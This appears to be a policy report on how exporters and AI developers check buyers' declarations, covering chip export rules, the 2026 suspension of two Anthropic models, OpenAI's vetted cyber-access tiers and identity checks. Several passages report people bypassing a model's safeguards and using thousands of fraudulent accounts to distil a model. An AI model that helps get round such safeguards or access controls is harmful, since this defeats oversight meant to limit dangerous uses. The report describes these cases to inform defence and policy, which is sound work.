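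Before the presumption, a data centre with Chinese customers could decline to answer questions about them and hope that the seller wanted the order badly enough to proceed. Now, if it doesn't answer, it usually won't get the chips, so it must either disclose those customers or lie about them. Operators that were merely reluctant to discuss their customers will probably disclose them, but an operator that is willing to lie can produce a false customer list, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly produced false leases.

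Customer records are more useful than a signed assurance because they contain names and ownership details that the exporter can check. An exporter that doubts them could contact a customer, compare the list with the data centre's invoices, or ask why small businesses need thousands of chips. The note requires the exporter to obtain the records and be able to produce them, but not to test them. Unless something in the file looks wrong, the exporter is still largely relying on the data centre's word, though about more specific facts than before.

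A data centre that promises its supplier not to serve Chinese companies and later serves them breaks its contract. Under the rule, BIS now also treats this change of use as a transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence whether or not it signed anything. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

If a shipment does not need a licence, the supplier must tell the recipient that the recipient will need one before providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review (2026) adds that the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

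Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that may face restrictions on future supplies, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The transition rule applies to a "significant" volume of computing. BIS did not define "significant", but law firms assume it means 12 million TPP.

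BIS may not be able to enforce all of this, because its authority over rented computing is unsettled. WilmerHale point out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the licences for current rentals would lift. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, calls the majority overwhelming, but the bill has not become law. A foreign operator that wants more American chips may comply without challenging BIS's authority in court, since BIS can restrict its future purchases in other ways.

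### An exclusion for recommendation systems

The data-centre control does not apply if the Chinese companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. BIS excluded recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

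To use the exclusion, the exporter or other party transferring the chips submits a report to BIS online, following web instructions that BIS says may change. The filer benefits because the report lets it supply the chips without a licence.

It is surprising that the rules accept a declaration of purpose, because purpose is harder to verify than ownership. The same H100 can rank shoes for a Chinese retailer in the afternoon and train a language model at night. The exporter is in another country and cannot see the work, so it has to rely on what the data centre says, and the data centre has to rely partly on what the retailer says. Kartik's model suggests that many buyers will claim the least restricted category, which here requires no licence.

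The report is still more useful than a form in the seller's files, because it gives BIS a list of sites to inspect and because lying in it is a false statement to a US agency, which carries criminal and civil penalties. The data centre's operator could also look for signs that the chips are being used for something else. Demand for recommendations would tend to rise and fall with the number of people shopping, while a large training run may keep thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. An independent reviewer with access to usage logs could test the claim without reading the retailer's data, although a customer that mixed the two kinds of work would be harder to catch.

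### Malaysia and four other countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS decides each application individually. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces export controls, and whether its government cooperates with BIS.

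For the order of fifty servers, the American manufacturer can therefore no longer decide alone that the Malaysian director's form is good enough, because an official can question the director's statements and refuse the licence.

Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. The report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This exemption spares large American cloud companies from applying for every shipment to their data centres in Malaysia, and exporters can easily confirm from public filings where these companies are headquartered.

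The exemption is riskier when the buyer is a small company. If Hao Global, the Texas front company, had opened an office in Kuala Lumpur and ordered chips for it, its claim to be headquartered in the United States would have been true, and the exporter could have treated the order as exempt. The ban on shipping with knowledge of diversion would still have applied, but the exporter would have had to notice that the company had been dormant for years.

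The monthly reports also arrive too late to prevent a quick diversion. An exporter has until the first business day of the following month to report a shipment, so BIS might not learn of a 2 March delivery until early April. The alleged Super Micro diversion of spring 2025 took about three weeks. But the reports give BIS a running list of exempt shipments, with quantities, from which inspectors could randomly choose sites to visit.

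For the United Arab Emirates, which is subject to a different licence requirement, the exception covers only certain entities that the US government has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight. Checking a buyer's name against a list relies less on the buyer's declaration than checking whether the buyer fits a description, but new companies have to wait for approval.

The November rule abolished two schemes that took opposite approaches to trust. Under the first, which began in October 2024, BIS could certify a foreign data centre as a "validated end-user". Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that American exporters could then supply the centre without individual licences, and that the host country's government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure.

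The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to control chip exports worldwide, included an exception for smaller orders. It would have let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. According to JD Supra, the final recipient had to sign a certification before using the exception, and BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, just over 200 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many buyers would have made false certifications. Its successor sets a limit less than half as high on the computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence, although the two limits measure different things.

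### Chips made to a customer's design

A Chinese company can also obtain advanced chips by designing them and ordering them from a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Like a server manufacturer, the foundry knows who placed the order, but the chips may be for somebody else.

This appears to have happened at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order had resembled the component. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January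 2025, but the listing does not prove that Sophgo lied to TSMC.

The same month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any chip from an advanced production line was a restricted data-centre chip, even if the designer said it was for a phone. A foundry could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer or if the designer met BIS's criteria for an "authorised" designer. It could also overcome it if the foundry itself or an approved packaging company, which turns the bare silicon into a finished chip, attested to the chip's characteristics, such as a low transistor count.

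The November rule narrowed the attestation routes for designers that are located in China, the five diversion-risk countries or various other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to National Law Review, these designers must now generally be approved or authorised themselves. Foundries must check a designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately, because either can trigger the stricter treatment.

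An attestation about a chip's transistors is better evidence than most buyer declarations because it concerns a physical property and comes from a company that has handled the chip. BIS has nonetheless stopped relying on such attestations for many of the designers it considers risky. One plausible reason is that the foundries and packaging companies that make them earn money from the order. Another is that they do not establish who really ordered the chip, which was the question in the Huawei episode.

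Vetting the designer addresses that question more directly, but it also burdens honest companies. Holland & Knight warn that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain groups of US partner countries can qualify as authorised. Israeli companies cannot, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS could also approve a designer that later acts for a hidden customer, so a foundry would still have reason to compare each new design with chips it is not allowed to make.

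### Selling H200s to China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on more declarations for some chip sales to China itself. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify several facts about the supply, the buyer and the product.

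| Claim | Who vouches for it | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough of the product for US customers | The exporter | None required |
| Production for China will not take foundry capacity from US customers | The exporter | None required |
| China will receive no more than half the volume sold to US customers | The exporter | None required, though BIS could compare sales and export records |
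| The buyer has adequate security procedures | The exporter, based on what the buyer demonstrates | None required |
| The buyer checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access | The buyer, through the exporter | None required |
| The chip performs within the limits | The exporter | A third party tests it in the United States |

BIS requires independent testing only for claims about the chip's performance. Those claims probably need it least, because Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications and thousands of customers can measure them. A test could still catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under the H200's name.

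The exporter should know its own sales, and BIS can demand its records, so BIS does not have to take the claims about supply entirely on trust. A prediction about foundry capacity is harder to prove false. If American customers had to wait longer for chips six months later, the exporter could blame unexpected demand, and BIS would have to show that the exporter had not believed its own forecast.

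The claims about the buyer are the most important for security and the hardest to test. A Chinese cloud company might satisfy the exporter with a written policy on screening customers and then give an account to a contractor working for the military. The exporter would have certified honestly. The contractor would have lied, but to a company in China, where an American prosecutor could not reach it. US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site there. BIS can refuse the licence if it doubts the buyer, but once the chips arrive, it has little evidence about their users beyond what the buyer chooses to provide.

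BIS requires the exporter to vouch for a Chinese buyer's security procedures, and the exporter has a large sale at stake. The certification would be much more reliable if BIS required an independent auditor to confirm those procedures, as the third party does for the chip's performance. China might not allow such audits, and BIS would then have to decide whether an unverified promise is enough.

### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

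In January 2024 the US Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept accounts. The proposal carried out two presidential orders, one signed by Donald Trump in January 2021 and the other by Joe Biden in October 2023.

Each provider would have needed a written programme, adapted to its own risks, for collecting and verifying customers' details. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), the checks would have extended to a customer's beneficial owners, and American providers would have had responsibilities for their foreign resellers. A Chinese company that rented through a Singaporean subsidiary would therefore have had to declare its ownership, and the provider would have had to check it. The programme would have been less useful against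 a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese client, because the start-up's identity and owners would have been genuine.

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the checks would be expensive, require them to collect personal data they did not otherwise need, and drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. They also argued that criminals would use stolen identities. The risk of stolen identities is a reason to design the checks well, but the risk of losing customers is more serious, because a rule that covered only American providers would have left foreign competitors free to accept a customer's form without checking it.

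The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order, which contains the instruction to verify foreign customers' identities, remained in place. The November 2026 rule instead controls the supply of chips to data centres and requires chip suppliers to ask who the data centres' customers are. This deals with the objection about foreign competitors, because the rule also applies to chips subject to American export controls in data centres that foreign companies own.

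The new control covers only data centres outside the United States. Chips in Virginia have not been exported, so the rule as written does not cover a Chinese company that rents them, as National Law Review points out. Other US rules still restrict support for foreign military and weapons programmes, but a provider can apply them only if it knows or suspects who its customer is. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify their customers.

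## How AI developers decide who may use restricted models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everybody.

### The June 2026 directive

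Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

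The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company later said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

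Checking the account holder's passport would not have been enough for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which send requests for whoever is using them. A request from an American company's software might have come from an employee in Toronto. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, lost access and sued the government on 23 June.

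Accounts differ on whom the order barred. Anthropic wrote "any foreign national", and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* took this to mean anyone who is not a US national. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and S&P Global (2026) describe a ban on any "foreign person". The export regulations' definition of that term excludes US permanent residents and people granted asylum in the United States.

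The government did not publish the letter, but the extract that News Times quotes mentions a "deemed export", the regulations' term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country. The usual definition of "foreign person", which excludes green card holders, therefore probably applied. If so, a German engineer in California with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5, even though she is a foreign national in the everyday sense and her passport would have suggested she was barred.

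Anthropic could have asked each user to tick a box saying "I am a US citizen or permanent resident". Neither its two statements nor the published extracts of the letter mention this option, so there is no public evidence that anyone considered or offered it. It would have been risky for Anthropic. If a million people had ticked the box and one in a thousand had lied, Anthropic would have made 1,000 unlicensed exports. At the civil maximum of $374,474 each, the penalties could have reached about $374 million, while the users abroad who lied would have risked little more than losing their accounts.

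Anthropic published its new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the letter, according to ConductAtlas, which compares versions of the policy. Mondaq notes that the policy lets the company collect data on citizenship and presumes that the directive was the reason, but the policy came first. Some readers took the change as a sign that Anthropic was preparing to check nationality. However, Anthropic's Shihipar said that identity verification was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

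### How access returned

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For Mythos 5, the government was now approving organisations instead of considering each user's nationality. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, even though Canadian members of the public still could not use Fable 5.

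Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. None of its published commitments involves checking nationality. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with restrictions on what the model would do rather than on who could use it.

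The directive may have been unlawful. Mayer Brown notes that it treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS's authority over remote access was as unsettled for models as for rented computing. The controls lasted only 18 days, so it remains unclear whether a developer could have satisfied the government with better identity checks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the list of names

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI describing these customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

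That wording leaves the government's role unclear. Sharing a name could mean that officials investigated the customer and could refuse it, or only that they received a list of names. The government clearly approved Anthropic's partners. Mondaq also describes OpenAI's customers as "approved organizations", but OpenAI itself claims only to have shared their names.

A list of named partners largely avoids the problem of front companies, because a developer choosing a few dozen partners will pick organisations it already knows. But it puts less familiar organisations at a disadvantage. A three-person security firm that protects rural hospitals may need the model more than a bank does, but nobody in Washington will have heard of it. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step", and one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since become generally available with standard safeguards.

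### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI also has a permanent scheme that accepts applications from strangers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The scheme is now called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds specialised cybersecurity models and allows more dangerous work, such as writing code to exploit a weakness during an authorised test. Only organisations can apply for Red.

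An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an account, secure it with a physical key and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check involves a government identity document, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, an outside company, carries out the identity check. OpenAI then weighs the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can help strengthen computer security more widely, and it can reject applicants who have passed the identity check.

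The physical key stores a passkey, a secret it uses to log the user in without revealing that secret. A criminal who steals the user's password or tricks them into visiting a fake login page still cannot get in. Biometric Update reports that individual members needed a key from 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's help page gives existing members until 1 October.

An identity check only establishes who opened the account. The passkey helps ensure that the same person is still using it, which matters because an account with fewer restrictions is worth stealing. But the passkey cannot stop a verified member from lending the key to a friend or typing in questions for a paying customer. The member is then a front for a hidden user, like the companies that order chips for hidden buyers.

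The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had wrongly gained access.

Organisations apply through a form similar to the buyer declarations used for chips. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian edition of the form with the main legal terms in English, requires the customer to represent and warrant that its answers are "true and correct in all respects". Giving a false answer or failing to report a change is a material breach of the contract. The customer agrees to limit access to its own staff and to use it only for authorised security work. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of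 the account, and the usual limit on its liability does not apply.

The company warrants the answers absolutely, but the person who signs certifies them only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The signer of BIS's form does the same, though here the certification is made after reasonable inquiry.

After signing and submitting OpenAI's form, the applicant must also show a government identity document and provide basic information about the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a review of the organisation's eligibility before access is enabled, and Red needs a separate approval. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI requires a further approval and accepts requests through its programming interface only from an agreed list of internet addresses.

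These checks cover identity and, to some extent, eligibility, but the most important claim is still backed only by the customer's word. Daybreak members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and a request to break into a bank's login page can look the same whether or not the bank has hired the tester. OpenAI can watch for suspicious patterns and cut off an account, but in many cases it would have to ask the bank to be sure the test was authorized. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

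As with chips, the penalties for lying should deter an established security company far more than one that somebody set up last month.

### Biology and other developers

OpenAI announced a scheme for biologists about six months before it launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Its safety document for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a special access programme for life-science research that would give vetted institutions a less restricted version of the model for work such as defence against biological weapons. OpenAI said it would relax only the safeguards that interfered with approved work and would keep those against making weapons.

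A developer can check a biologist's eligibility more easily than a hacker's, because legitimate work with dangerous organisms usually takes place in an institution whose laboratory and safety committee would have records of the applicant. The applicant's purpose is harder to check, because an experiment that helps to design a vaccine may need some of the same knowledge as one that makes a virus spread more easily. And as Esvelt said of the DNA suppliers, nobody has given companies a list of legitimate researchers and projects.

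Since November 2024, researchers have been able to use a form to request the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. They may use the weights only for non-commercial purposes and may not pass them on. The company decides each request at its own discretion. The restriction seems to protect Google's commercial interests at least as much as public safety, but the method is the same. An applicant describes a purpose, and the developer decides whether to believe it before releasing the weights.

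| Access | What the developer takes on the user's word | What it or the government checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 from 26 June 2026 | That the partner controls what its staff do | The organisation, which the US government approves |
| First release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not public | OpenAI chooses the customers and shares their names with the government |
| Daybreak Blue for individuals | Purpose, and permission to test a system | Identity document, device signals, physical key |
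| Daybreak for organisations | The same, plus a promise not to share access | Applicant's identity, business information, eligibility |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Non-commercial purpose, and a promise not to share the file | The request, at Google DeepMind's discretion |

### Who owns the customer

None of the identity checks above would reveal that a customer is owned by a Chinese company. Anthropic was concerned that Chinese groups were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer itself operates.

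The clause would bar the Malaysian company in the earlier example, because a company in Shenzhen owns all of it through a Singaporean firm. Partial ownership is harder to judge. If the Shenzhen company held 60 per cent of the Singaporean firm, which held 60 per cent of the Malaysian one, it would have a majority at each step but only 36 per cent of the economic interest. US financial sanctions use a similar threshold and would count the Malaysian company as owned by the Shenzhen one. Anthropic's policy also refers more generally to control from an unsupported region, which would presumably bar the Malaysian company too.

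The clause is harder to enforce than to interpret. A developer can use a customer's internet address, phone number and bank card to estimate where it is, but not to identify its shareholders. The developer can ask a large customer for ownership records while negotiating a contract. It would lose money doing the same for a start-up that spends $50 a month, and the start-up can sign up through a website without speaking to anyone. For small customers, the clause mostly works as a declaration that lets the developer close an account if it learns from another source that the declaration was false.

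An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the clause would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is only the company's own estimate, but it suggests that some affected customers were large and easy to identify. Openly Chinese-owned businesses will leave when told to, but a business that has hidden its owner can keep its access until somebody notices.

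*OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also restricting access for "higher-risk entities and jurisdictions". Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. A restriction by region is easier to apply than one by ownership, but it doesn't stop a foreign subsidiary located in a permitted country.

### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the most detailed public account of customers lying to get access to a model. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and many companies do it lawfully with their own models. Anthropic does not sell to China and forbids customers from using Claude's answers to train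 competing models.

The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could make in a few weeks. A limit on each account's use would therefore have missed most of this activity, just as a check on large chip orders misses a buyer who splits an order among forty companies.

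Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing accounts, many of which sent similar prompts in coordinated bursts, shared payment methods or used the same infrastructure. Some of the traffic came through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts from internet addresses and technical details of the requests, which in some cases it matched to the public profiles of the companies' staff. Other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems.

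Other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its restrictions, including routing requests through third parties to hide their origin. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

Anthropic did not publish the account records or the prompts in full, so independent researchers could not test the attributions or the count. It is also hard to know how much the copying helped. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek contain little text compared with a modern training run, although a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for tighter controls on China. These interests don't make its account false, but they would be a reason to let an independent auditor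 see the logs.

The scale of the fraud suggests that declarations alone are inadequate. Customers normally have to accept the developer's terms to open an account, so the people behind these accounts had presumably broken those terms thousands of times. If an account costs almost nothing to replace, closing it barely penalizes the customer.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters most often exploited. Some of these routes offer special terms to people who claim to belong to a deserving group, as do trusted-access schemes. Any such scheme will attract false claims unless the developer verifies membership.

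Requiring identity documents could make fraud on this scale much more expensive. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify with a government identity document before using some of its models, and it said that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, if a reseller had 20,000 accounts and each belonged to a separate organisation, it would need 20,000 documents to verify them all within 90 days. It might still buy stolen documents or pay people to verify accounts and hand them over, but either would cost far more than inventing an email address.

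### When the buyer has the file

In these cases the developer could at least close the accounts. A developer that releases a model's weights loses that option and usually relies on a licence that the user accepts before downloading. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts many such models, a developer can also require users to fill in a form. The developer can then review each request by hand or let the website approve everyone who completes the form, in which case the form collects names without keeping anyone out.

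In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied and described their work. Within about a week, somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. Meta released later versions openly to people who accepted its licence, which banned military uses.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and planning. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little given how much China was spending on AI.

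The second argument may well be right about ChatBIT, which was a modest project based on a small model. But the licence could do little in practice, whether or not anyone involved had filled in a form. Meta might never have known about the project if the researchers hadn't published a paper on it. Once it knew, it could declare the use unauthorised, but it had no account to close, no record of what the model was doing and little prospect of suing a Chinese military institute.

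A breach of this kind is permanent for technical reasons too, because the file keeps working after the licence ends. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Anthropic responded by adding a better filter for Fable 5, but the developer can't do that here.

This makes the vetting of applicants much less forgiving. If a developer approves 1,000 people for a hosted model and one of them is dishonest, that person gets one account's worth of use until somebody notices. If it approves the same 1,000 people to download the weights, one leak gives the file to everyone. Suppose each applicant independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is

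1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 applicants, the chance of a leak is more than 99 per cent. If checks halved each applicant's chance of leaking, the chance of a leak among the first thousand would still be 39 per cent. For weights that could do serious harm, even careful vetting protects the developer only if the group is very small.

### Objections to identity checks

Users complained about Anthropic's policy on identity checks, and many of the complaints were about Persona, the company that handles the documents. Persona's investors include Peter Thiel, whose ties to the security industry some users distrust. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, who replied that Thiel has "no role in our operations or decision-making". Her reply answers the complaint about Thiel, but users may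 still reasonably object to any private company keeping a scan of their face.

The law treats such scans as sensitive. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* notes that EU law puts biometric data in a special category with stricter rules. In Illinois, a company that collects facial geometry without proper consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 for each violation. Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021, according to The Next Web. A developer that checks millions of users to reduce one legal risk could therefore create another large one.

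The documents can also leak. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside company that handled its customer support. People can't change their face or date of birth as they would a stolen password. This risk is a good reason to check only people who want restricted abilities and to delete the images afterwards.

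People who won't provide documents for OpenAI's Daybreak checks can keep using ChatGPT with the standard safeguards. OpenAI defends the checks mainly by arguing that they let it offer powerful tools to more defenders than it otherwise could. It is presumably comparing them with something like the short list of partners for GPT-5.6.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers can suspend the accounts of people who test their models in good faith, and that access programmes let a company favour researchers it likes. They proposed that independent bodies such as universities help decide who gets access. This would also help with verification, since a university knows who works there and doesn't profit from selling access. It would do less for researchers without an institution, who currently cannot apply for Daybreak Red.

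Foreign users can be refused because of where they are, even if they meet every other requirement. OpenAI says it may extend Daybreak to more regions, but it cannot approve people outside the supported regions under its current identity and eligibility requirements. The Canadian developers at Legion had even less recourse during the June directive. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic had merely "complied with the government's command", so the developers had nothing to gain by proving anything to Anthropic.

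Developers have been least convincing on how they treat eligible applicants who are rejected by mistake. Almost any check will reject some eligible people, and where they greatly outnumber ineligible applicants, they can make up most of the rejections. OpenAI sometimes lets a rejected applicant try again. But its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain which check the person failed, so an honest security researcher may not know what to correct.

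## Checks that can be added to a declaration

A seller that doubts a declaration can check parts of it before the sale, after delivery or while the buyer uses what it bought. No single check covers identity, eligibility and conduct. For example, a search for the buyer's owners tests eligibility, but the seller would need another check, such as a system that locates the servers, to find out where they are a year later.

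### Searching for the buyer's owners

To check beneficial ownership, the seller asks the Malaysian company for its shareholders, looks up each corporate shareholder in its own country's register, and continues until it reaches people or a well-known company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that exporters use specialised platforms that search company filings and other public records for links to restricted buyers. The search can find links the buyer left out, such as a director who also sits on the board of a company in Shenzhen.

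Avellar considers this search effective before export but unsuitable for continuous monitoring, so the seller would have to repeat it to notice a later takeover. The results also can't be more accurate than the registers. Britain's register accepted unverified names for nine years, and a nominee with a passport can still pass its new identity check.

Exporters can use the same public records to test part of the conduct claim by comparing the declared use with the customer's usual business. The comparison costs little next to a $15 million order, and it would have raised doubts about Janford, the Tampa property company that ordered AI chips. It would not expose a front company with a plausible business and no Chinese shareholders.

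### Inspections and independent auditors

An inspection after delivery checks whether the servers are at the declared address and whether the declared company is running them. Avellar describes visits as effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A video tour directed by an auditor costs less but is easier to stage, and a dishonest operator could now generate the video with AI.

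BIS cannot make many visits itself. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, reports that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and supervise. An auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. If auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted.

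That estimate relies on most chips being in large data centres. At seventy inspections a month, auditors would make 420 visits in six months, which could cover 950,000 chips only if the average site had more than 2,000. If the Malaysian company's fifty servers contain eight chips each, it has 400 chips. Auditors would probably visit a site of that size less often, which would give smugglers a reason to keep each site small.

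Grunewald puts the cost of the audits at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for a trip that may involve flights and a technician. But even at ten times that cost, the audits would add only 0.05 per cent of the chips' price each year.

The auditor's independence is a bigger worry than the cost. The importer would pay for the audit and could prefer a firm that asks few questions, like the "friendly" auditor that one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly arranged. Under the proposal, BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to carry it out. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest further by choosing the auditor itself.

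Counting servers doesn't reveal who is using them over the internet. An auditor would also need the right to read the data centre's customer contracts and compare them with its invoices.

### How signal delay locates a chip

Location verification tests a promise about where the chips will stay. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

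Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and the signed reply arrives after 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km

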